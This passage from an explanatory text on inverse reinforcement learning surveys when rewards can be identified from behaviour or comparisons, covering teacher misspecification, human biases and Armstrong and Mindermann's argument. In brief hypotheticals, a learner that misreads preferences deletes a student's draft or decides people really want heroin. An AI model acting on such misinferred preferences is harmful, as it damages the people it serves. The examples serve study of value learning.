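Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a step depend on the state it leads to, as well as on the starting state and the action. Behaviour can then also leave open how much each possible outcome is worth. Suppose a person must decide whether to go on a picnic before knowing the weather, and sun and rain are equally likely. If a sunny picnic is worth 6 points and a rainy one 2, the average is 4. It is also 4 if sun is worth 8 and rain 0, or if sun is worth 0 and rain 8. Only the average affects what the person does, so the learner can't even infer whether they prefer sun or rain.

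Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind *$S'$-redistribution*, where $S'$ stands for the successor state, the one the step leads to. It is any change in the rewards that leaves the average for every state and action the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big]$$

An outcome that can't happen has no weight in the average, so its reward can be anything.

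### What each kind of data determines

The behaviour of an *optimal* person reveals which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are. In the train example, staying at home could be worth 8.9 points or minus a thousand. There are also places an optimal person never goes, and the rewards there can be almost anything that doesn't make going there attractive. Skalse and colleagues exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere, which passed Ng and Russell's test, by assuming that an optimal person takes every one of the best actions at least sometimes. An action the person never takes must then be worse.

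*Noisily rational* behaviour also reveals the size of the gaps. If we rearrange the formula for choice probabilities, the gap in value between two actions is

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

In the train example with $\beta = 1$, the ratio of 148 to 1 gives a gap of 5. Potential shaping, redistribution, and the rewards in places the person can't reach remain undetermined. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same is true of a maximum-causal-entropy teacher.

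This result assumes unlimited data, and large gaps take a lot of data to measure. A learner that watches a hundred of the traveller's choices has about an even chance of never seeing them stay at home, in which case it can't tell a gap of 5 points from one of 50. The learner also needs to know $\beta$, because a gap of 50 points with $\beta = 0.1$ produces the same choices as a gap of 5 with $\beta = 1$. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

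The learner can also ask the person to compare trajectories. Suppose they are noisily rational about this too, and may compare *fragments*, which are finite pieces of a trajectory of any length. Then one of the comparisons is between a single step and a fragment in which nothing happens. If the person prefers the step with probability $p$, its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

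The learner can therefore work out the reward of every possible step, and so whether the traveller likes B. With $\beta = 0.5$, someone with the goal-only reward would choose the ride from A to B over nothing half the time, and someone with the split reward about 90% of the time.

But the person has to judge the fragment only on what happens in it. If they approve of a ride to B because B is on the way to Goal, the learner will conclude that they like B. Most people would probably find it hard to ignore where the train is going.

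Comparisons of *whole trajectories* avoid this difficulty, but they reveal less. The complete trip returns 9 under either reward function, so comparing complete trips cannot distinguish the two functions. If the person is noisily rational, these comparisons leave undetermined any potential shaping that gives all the starting states the same potential, as well as the rewards of steps that never occur. They do settle the question about the weather, because the person can compare a picnic that turned out sunny with one that turned out rainy.

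The table also includes *noiseless* comparisons, in which the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return:

| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays open | Reveals whether B is wanted for itself? | Enough for planning in the same surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at the start; unreachable steps | No | Yes |
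| Noisily rational behaviour | All shaping; redistribution; unreachable steps | No | Yes |
| Optimal behaviour | All of these, and the size of every gap | No | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps; the scale, and sometimes everything except order and sign | Yes | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping with equal potentials at the start, unreachable steps and the scale | No | Not always |

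Practitioners can often ignore the problem because they can use almost any of these sources if they want a machine to do the same job in the same place (see the last column).

The sources can't all be ranked from most to least informative. One source is at least as informative as another if someone could compute the other from it. For instance, the exact probabilities in noisy comparisons also reveal which option would win a noiseless one. But noisily rational behaviour and noiseless comparisons of fragments each reveal something the other doesn't. The traveller's behaviour shows that the trip is 5 points better than staying at home, while noiseless comparisons give only the order of the options. One noiseless judgment that the ride to B is worth exactly nothing rules out the split reward, which no amount of behaviour can do.

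Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of this kind always leaves less undetermined than either does alone. They also found that most sources leave much the same things undetermined if the environment stays fixed, and they suggested watching the person in several environments.

### Why noise reveals strength of preference

Someone who makes mistakes is more informative than someone who doesn't, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks an option that is better by 1 point about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 5 points more than 99% of the time. A person who never makes mistakes picks the better option every time in both cases, so the learner finds out which option is better but not by how much.

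When outcomes depend on chance, the learner needs to know how much the person values each outcome, as well as how they rank them. Suppose a safe option is worth 2 points and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 0 or some larger amount. If the larger amount is 3, the risky option averages 1.5 points and the person should choose the safe option. If it is 10, the average is 5 and they should choose the risky one. The person ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the learner couldn't tell from rankings alone which option to take.

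Noiseless comparisons sometimes reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing something worth 1 point twice in a row returns 1.9 points. If the person is exactly indifferent between that and doing something else once, the second thing must be worth 1.9 times as much as the first. An exact tie determines this ratio, but it happens only by coincidence, and some environments have no such ties.

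All of this depends on people making mistakes in the way the formula assumes. For a comparison between two options, the formula is called the *Bradley–Terry model*, and developers of language models commonly use it to turn people's choices between two replies into scores. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives two comparisons for which it goes wrong. In one, the replies are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the other, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. How often people make a mistake here depends on how easy the difference is to see, not on how much it matters. They would choose the better reply nearly 100% of the time in both comparisons, so the model gives avoiding the spelling mistake as much weight as avoiding the dangerous advice.

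According to the same work, real datasets usually contain only one comparison between any two replies, so nobody observes the frequencies. When people rated the strength of their preferences directly, the model predicted their ratings poorly.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that more data of this kind wouldn't help. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

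$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{attention} \times (\text{difference in reward}) + \text{default}$$

where the default is a pull towards one of the options that has nothing to do with its reward. If someone picks an option 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. They may be paying full attention to a difference of 1 point, or paying a tenth as much attention to a difference of 10. They may even think the option is 5 points worse, and choose it because of a default of 6. In fact, any reward function fits any set of choice frequencies if the defaults are free to vary. A larger model or a prior over rewards doesn't remove the ambiguity unless it includes some assumption that separates reward from attention and defaults.

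The comparisons also have to connect the items to each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the Bradley–Terry model determines the scores of a fixed set of items, up to a constant added to all of them, if the graph of comparisons is "strongly connected". This means that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If people have compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the learner can raise every poem's score by a million and fit the data equally well.

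### Taking the reward function somewhere else

Redistribution does no harm as long as the probabilities stay the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that it can do almost unlimited harm when they change. Let $T_1$ be the transition probabilities where the learner watched the person, and $T_2$ those where it will use what it learned. Choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. Then some reward function $R_2$ is a redistribution of the true one under $T_1$, and satisfies

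$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T_2(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] = L(s,a)$$

for every state and action where $T_1$ and $T_2$ differ. So a reward function can fit the person's behaviour perfectly in the old environment and have any average rewards whatsoever in the new one.

The proof needs only two linear equations, and the picnic shows how it works. Let sun be worth $x$ and rain $y$. The person's behaviour fixes the average at 4 when sun and rain are equally likely:

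$$0.5x + 0.5y = 4$$

Now suppose the learner moves somewhere slightly sunnier, where the chance of sun is 60%. We can ask for a reward function that makes a picnic there worth 100 points:

$$0.6x + 0.4y = 100$$

The solution is $x = 484$ and $y = -476$. A learner with this reward function would predict the person's behaviour perfectly in the old place, but in the new place it would cancel almost any other plan to have a picnic.

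These numbers are absurd, and a reasonable learner wouldn't consider them. If it considers only reward functions that value every picnic between $-10$ and 10 points, then sun must be worth between $-2$ and 10, and a picnic in the new place between 2.8 and 5.2. The theorem guarantees that bad reward functions exist, but not that a reasonable learner will pick one. When the size of rewards is limited, a small change in the probabilities can do only limited damage.

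The theorem also applies only if the reward may depend on the successor state. If it depends on just the present state and the action, as in much of the literature, there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues say that this restriction is a harmless convention for someone writing a reward function for a task, who can always add states to the description. But a learner inferring a reward function may have no data about those states, so the restriction is then a real assumption.

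Potential shaping can cause the same difficulty even when the learner has the data. Suppose "at a sunny picnic" and "at a rainy picnic" are two states, and the person can only enjoy each one or put up with it. Giving one state a positive potential and the other an equal negative one shifts reward between sun and rain without affecting any choice. The learner needs to see the person do something that depends on the weather, such as going home early when it rains.

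### Assumptions that pick out one answer

One way to get a single answer is to supply the missing numbers. Economists usually do this with an *anchor action*, which is one action in each state whose reward the analyst fixes in advance, typically at zero. The rest then follows in three steps, which Kang sets out:

1. The choice frequencies give the gap in value between every other action and the anchor.
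2. The anchor's known reward links the value of each state to the values of the states that the anchor leads to. This gives one equation and one unknown per state, and the equations have a single solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from the value of each action leaves its reward.

In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is the decision to replace it, and the analyst supplies the cost of a new engine. This anchor is reasonable because the cost is on record. Van der Laan and colleagues allow other anchors, such as a fixed average reward in each state or a few rewards measured directly.

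Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation and doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true for describing behaviour, but the resulting reward function may still be the wrong one. In the train example, setting the anchor rewards to zero gives a reward of 0 for staying at home and for travelling from B to Goal, since that is the only thing to do at B. The three steps then give 5 points for travelling from A to B. The learner's unique answer would be that the person loves B and doesn't care about Goal.

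Another approach is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. *Adversarial IRL*, a method from 2018, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and is designed to separate what the classifier learns into a reward for each state and a potential. Kang shows that this separation works under four conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action's outcome must be certain, the states must be linked in the right way and all appear in the data, and training must reach its exact optimum. If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns. The train example fails the third, because B has only one way out. The points in the table could just as well be rewards for being at B and at Goal, and the learner still couldn't separate them.

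Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the simplest explanation instead. They studied rewards that change over time, which makes matters worse because every moment can have its own potentials. One of their methods finds the reward function that changes as few times as possible while still explaining the behaviour. They tested it in a simulated world of 25 squares, over 50 time steps, with true rewards that changed five times:

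| Trajectories | Changes found, on average | Agreement with the true periods (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data, the method infers a simpler explanation than the true one. That is a sensible way to fail, but eight million demonstrations is a huge number for a world with 25 squares, and no person could provide that many.

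Shehab and colleagues' other method assumes that the rewards are combinations of a few unknown features, such as being at home or being near water. They gave it the exact policy of a simulated agent, then moved the learned rewards to worlds with new barriers or with squares that were hard to leave. They measured how well the resulting policies predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true rewards, using average log-likelihood (higher is better). In the world with barriers, the true rewards scored $-1.250$ and their method $-1.252$. Two earlier IRL methods scored $-1.355$ and $-1.324$, both worse than keeping the agent's old policy, which scored $-1.285$. So inferring a reward function can be worse than copying when the assumptions used to select it are wrong. Their own method's assumption was correct in this test because the simulation's true rewards were combinations of two features.

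### How quickly the error falls

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how fast a learner can approach the best answer the data allow. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to estimate the weights. Given enough trajectories, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, so quadrupling $n$ halves the error itself. If each action has only one possible outcome and the model of the teacher is correct, the squared error also grows in proportion to the number of features, and no method can do much better.

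The rate still holds if no weights fit the person exactly, but the learner then approaches the weights that fit best.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure a mistake in the weights by how much it affects behaviour. A weight that hardly affects what the person does can therefore stay badly wrong for a long time while the measured error is small. Some combinations of weights don't affect behaviour at all. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem assumes there are none, but they explain how to extend it by leaving such combinations out of the calculation. If the features in the train example are visiting B and reaching Goal, seeing more trips brings the learner closer to the total value of the journey, but it can't learn from any number of trips how to divide that total between the two.

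## Telling a person's preferences apart from their mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe Alice, who sets off for lunch by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she wanted a doughnut from the start, her route is odd, because another branch of the same shop was nearer. If she wanted to eat at the café, she failed to do so.

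Most people would guess that Alice gave in to temptation. A learner that assumes she is noisily rational can't infer this, because its model allows only random mistakes. It has to treat either the route or the doughnut as an accident. If the same thing happens most days, it will infer that she prefers doughnuts.

### Planners and rewards

The guess about temptation splits Alice's behaviour into something she wants and a flaw in how she goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't settle where to make the split. They use the word *planner* for the whole process, flaws included, that turns what a person wants into actions. Formally, a planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a person with planner $p$ and reward function $R$ follows the policy

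$$\pi = p(R)$$

Suppose the learner already knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, including what they would do in situations that never come up. It still has to find the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. But for any policy, there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward function is, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching the person in more environments helps with potential shaping but not with this problem, because $\pi$ already covers every situation.

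Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any behaviour at all:

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and is going through the motions |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | She wanted every step exactly as she took it |
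| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | She hated every step and always chose the worst one |

The last pair reverses both the planner and the reward function, which can be done to any account of a person. The reverse of a planner $p$ is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged. If "Alice wants the café but is easily tempted" fits her behaviour, so does "Alice wants to avoid the café but acts as if she wanted the opposite".

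### How wrong a machine could go

Suppose a machine acts for a person without knowing which of these reward functions is right. Its *regret* is the return it loses by following a policy $\pi$ when it could have followed the best one:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. To see why, take any $R$ and add up the regrets for $R$ and $-R$. The machine's own returns cancel:

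$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_R - \min_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_R$$

The right-hand side is the worst possible regret under $R$, and two numbers that add up to it can't both be less than half of it. For example, if one button is worth 1 point and another −1, but the machine doesn't know which is which, the worst regret is 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and no other method can guarantee less.

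Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. It applies only to the worst case, which might be very unlikely. To estimate how likely that case is, the learner needs a prior over planners and reward functions, and the obvious choice is one that favours simple explanations.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this prior, a version of Occam's razor, favours the wrong explanations. They measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

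1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy alone.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. "Give 1 point for whatever $\pi$ does" fully describes the greedy planner's reward function once $\pi$ is available.
3. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

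If those few lines take $c$ bits, then for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

$$K(\text{pair in the table}) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

The account we would want is probably longer, because it has to record which of Alice's actions were mistakes and how serious each was, and $\pi$ doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of the planner would need a figure for each. They also point out that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about what is rational in well-known puzzles. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

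A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the reasonable account is 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) longer than its rivals, the odds against it start at about $10^{30}$ to 1. Observing more behaviour doesn't change these odds, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. The reversed account of Alice adds only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes wanting the café from wanting to avoid it.

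Two accounts of a person can make identical predictions, but a machine that maximises the reward function from one may act very differently from a machine that uses the other. In physics, the choice between two such theories wouldn't matter. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either, because the predictions are the same. With people, as a comment on the post points out, a machine might infer that those who drink coffee every morning don't really want it and can't help themselves. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people really want heroin and that not trying it is their mistake.

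### How far the argument goes

The result depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable account of Alice, making that account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring $c$ to be small, but they never give a number. A reviewer of their draft for NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, similarly complained that the result isn't very impressive if the constants are large.

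This objection is weaker against the reversed account, since a minus sign adds little length to a description in any ordinary language. And a language in which the reasonable account was short would have to contain a good deal of information about human weaknesses, so choosing it would be another way of making assumptions about people.

The argument doesn't show that nobody can work out what other people want. People do it all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner needs some too, and can't get them from behaviour alone. (A learner that only has to predict or imitate Alice doesn't need them, because any compatible pair will do.)

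Knowing what the person was thinking might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, also called Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These reward functions are exact opposites, yet she calls either way. Knowing how she reached her decision would reveal which one she has, but only to someone who could already tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

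### Assuming a particular weakness

Evans and colleagues assumed that people may have one weakness, *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 5 points and a meal at the café at 8 points. She starts 6 steps from the doughnut shop and 8 steps from the café.

| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
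|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5/7 = 0.71 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 5 | 8/3 = 2.67 |

So she sets out for the café and changes her mind at the door. This can't happen with ordinary discounting, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as she approaches.

A learner that knows this about Alice can infer her preferences from what she did. If a doughnut is worth 5 points, the café must be worth more than 6.4, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 15, or she wouldn't have given in. Evans and colleagues' model likewise inferred that Alice prefers the café, but not by too much. It had to infer her preferences together with how impatient she was, how noisily she chose, what she believed, and whether she could foresee her own weakness. A second character, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route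 that avoids the shop.

They also tested whether people reason like this. They showed 120 people two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by either Alice's walk or Beth's. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation for the walk. Other participants, who saw the walks without the earlier trips, more often mentioned false beliefs or other preferences. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop.

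In another test, someone ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café on one. A learner that ignored temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 27 of 50 people (54%) also judged that the person preferred the café. Random guessing would produce about the same split, so this is weak evidence that people make the same inference as the model.

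### Beliefs that look like preferences

Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading to a noodle shop on the route, which she didn't know was closed. A learner that knows the shop is closed and assumes Beth knows too would rule out this explanation.

Her choice depends on how likely she thinks the shop is to be open, multiplied by how much she wants noodles. A 90% chance of something worth 5 points is as attractive as a 50% chance of something worth 9, so the learner can't tell a strong belief from a strong preference by her route alone. Rawat and Rust explain that both economists and IRL researchers assume people choose rationally given their beliefs about the results of their actions. An analyst who uses the true probabilities in place of those beliefs will mistake the effect of any false belief for a preference. Economists also use estimated preferences to calculate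 whether a policy makes people better off, so the mistake would affect that calculation.

The learner could avoid this problem by asking Beth whether she thought the shop was open, or by watching her when she can see that it is open.

### Learning the flaws from data

A learner built to assume a particular weakness may assume the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the delay to impatience may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might even delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

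Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but the reversed account also satisfies that assumption, so they needed another. They tried assuming either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested both in simulated grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. There were 12 kinds of simulated teacher, including some who gave in to temptation, some who saw only nearby rewards and some who were overconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of them also chose noisily. The learner saw 8,000 policies from each kind, and in the version with known rewards it was given the reward functions behind 7,000 of them. This table shows how much of the maximum reward it could then obtain by acting on its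 inferences, in per cent:

| Teacher | Assumes an optimal teacher | Assumes a noisily rational one | Learns the planner from known rewards | Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | Exact planning, assuming an optimal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisily rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
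| Noisy and easily tempted | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Among the first four methods, which all used the same kind of neural network, learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because the network only approximates planning. Exact planning did better than any of the networks for most teachers without noise, even biased ones, but it failed badly when the teacher was noisy. In these grids, then, unexpected noise reduced performance much more than unexpected bias did.

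When Shah and colleagues left out the optimal starting point, the average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because without the starting point the network could not determine whether the teachers were seeking rewards or avoiding them.

### The cost of a wrong teacher model

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the teacher do no harm. The learner assumes that a model $f$ turns reward functions into behaviour, but the teacher actually follows another model $g$. With unlimited data, the learner ends up with a reward function $R_h$ that explains what it saw:

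$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

Here $R^*$ is the teacher's true reward function. A modest aim is for $R_h$ to have the same optimal policies as $R^*$. A more ambitious aim is for $R_h$ to rank all policies in the same order as $R^*$ does.

| What the learner assumes | It gets the optimal policies right if the teacher | It gets the whole ranking right if the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal teacher | Is exactly as assumed | No guarantee, even if the assumption is true |
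| Noisily rational teacher | Takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Is noisily rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum-causal-entropy teacher | (No simple condition) | Fits the model, at any temperature |

Noisy rationality is the least restrictive of the three. If the teacher takes the best action more often than they make any particular mistake, the pattern of their mistakes doesn't matter for finding the best policy. But Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she usually goes into the doughnut shop when her best action at the door is to walk on.

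None of the three is robust to a wrong discount. Suppose a teacher with a discount of 0.5 can have 4 points now or 10 points one step later. Waiting is worth 5 points, 1 more than taking the 4 now. A learner that knows about the 4 points but assumes a discount of 0.9 will infer a later reward of 5.56 from the same choices, because that also makes waiting better by 1 point ($0.9 \times 5.56 - 4 = 1$). If it then plans for the teacher with the correct discount, it values waiting at only 2.78 and takes the 4 points. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rather arbitrarily. They also proved that none of the three is robust to wrong transition probabilities.

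These results are all-or-nothing, so a discount of 0.90 instead of 0.91 counts as a failure even if it makes little difference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error instead. On their scale, two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies alike and 1 apart if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. They concluded that even a very mild mistake about the teacher can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

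Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, though they began with a similar result. They measured the teacher model's error as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real choice probabilities, which is zero if the two agree. They proved that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible teacher whose choices differ from the model's by as little as you like, but for whom the learner's squared error in the reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

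They construct this teacher by adding a quirk. In their illustration, a teacher with one extreme kind of preference is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny range, which includes the action the learner saw. The range is so narrow that the model's predictions are still almost perfect. But the observed action is now strong evidence of the extreme preference, and the learner doesn't know that.

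Hong and colleagues think such quirks are unlikely in practice. They proved that if the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward parameters $\theta$, in a sense called strong log-concavity, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2\big] \leq \frac{2}{c} \times D$$

where $\tilde{\theta}$ is the learner's estimate, $\theta^*$ the truth, $D$ the average divergence in the states the teacher visits, and $c$ a constant that measures the curvature. So a better teacher model guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The limit is on the squared error, however, so halving the limit on the error itself takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

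The guarantee can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on $D$ for a learner that has the teacher's discount wrong. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.9 and 0.95, the limit is 80, and a divergence that large would allow the model to be wrong about almost everything.

Hong and colleagues' experiments went better than these limits suggest. They simulated teachers who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events or were still learning the task, and small errors in the teacher model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the teacher model more like these players, the learner's estimate of where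 the players were trying to land improved steadily.

In each experiment the learner had to find only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that unlimited data would single out one reward function. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues' results are encouraging for someone who already knows what the teacher is trying to do and needs to fill in a detail, but much less so for an auditor who doesn't know.

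### What mistakes can reveal

A learner can infer how strong a preference is from random mistakes, and sometimes from systematic ones too. Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 5 points and the café at either 8 or 100. If she were perfectly patient, she would walk past the doughnuts in both cases, and the learner couldn't tell how much she values the café. The impatient Alice gives in if the café is worth 8, but not if it is worth 100, because at the doughnut shop's door it still seems worth 33.

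Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this effect systematically in *Human irrationality*. They took the equation an optimal person would use to calculate the value of each state and altered one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produced optimists, for instance, and changing the discount produced short-sighted people. They simulated each kind of person in 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions, and gave the learner an exact model of the kind of person it was observing.

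After 30 steps of behaviour, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. The most informative people were strong optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. But Chan and colleagues compared the best strength of each bias with rationality, and many other strengths made inference worse. A teacher can't choose how biased to be, so this is a reason to model people's biases.

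A learner that treated biased people as noisily rational could do worse than one that had learned nothing. Before seeing any behaviour, a learner with 64 equally likely candidates gives the true one a probability of 1/64. With the wrong model, it can become confident in a false candidate and push the true one below 1/64. A learner that knew the kind of bias, but had only a rough idea of its strength, could avoid this and still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

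### Teachers who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. For example, a system that recommends films has to work out what someone likes while that person is still finding out. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of teacher who improve over time.

The first is a *no-regret* teacher. Over $T$ choices, this person loses at most $f(T)$ in total compared with always taking the best action $a^*$, and the average loss per choice shrinks to zero:

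$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R(a^*) - R(a_t)\big) \leq f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

The learner can do well here by assuming that the teacher's last action is the best one. When there is only one situation, the learner's total loss is at most $1 + f(T)$. If $f(T)$ is $\sqrt{T}$, the loss over 10,000 choices is at most 101 points, or about 0.01 per choice. But, as with an optimal teacher, no method can guarantee that the learner finds out how much worse the other actions are.

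The other kind of teacher always chooses noisily, but their estimates of the rewards become more accurate over time. The learner can count how often the teacher picks each option and use the noisily rational formula to work out the rewards. The learner's average error shrinks towards zero because the early choices, based on poor estimates, become a smaller part of the count. This requires the learner to know $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards, and the teacher's estimates to approach the truth. The last requirement rules out someone who stops trying comedies after one bad film and never finds out that they would have liked the rest.

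### Several imperfect teachers

Other teachers never become optimal, but the learner may have several of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case without modelling the teachers' mistakes. For each teacher $k$, someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that teacher's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every teacher stays within their limit.

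Adding a teacher never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues proved that the set must shrink if the new teacher spends enough time on combinations of state and action that no earlier teacher covered, and performs well enough. For example, if earlier teachers covered 50 combinations and the new one spends 20% of their time on others, a declared shortfall below $0.2/50 = 0.004$ is enough. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards of all combinations to add up to 1, so a typical reward is also very small.

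They also proved that the learner can recover nearly the right set of reward functions without seeing a near-optimal teacher. The teachers must be varied enough that every seriously wrong reward function would put at least one of them over their limit, so the limits can't be too loose. Two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and one on ranking the teachers, can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data from which this method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer.

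Like Ng and Russell's original test, this method never rules out a reward function that values everything equally, so the learner still needs a way to break ties. The declared limits are normative assumptions, because the teachers' behaviour can't show how far it falls short of what they want. If someone overrates a teacher and sets the limit too low, the learner may rule out the true reward function, and no later demonstration can restore it.

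## How people change their behaviour when they mean to teach

A teacher who knows that a learner is watching can act in ways that are easier to learn from. If the walker in the park finds grass acceptable and wants the robot to know it, they should cross the lawn, because the robot couldn't tell this from a walk along the pavement. Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a model of showing and tested it on people.

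### Choosing the most informative walk

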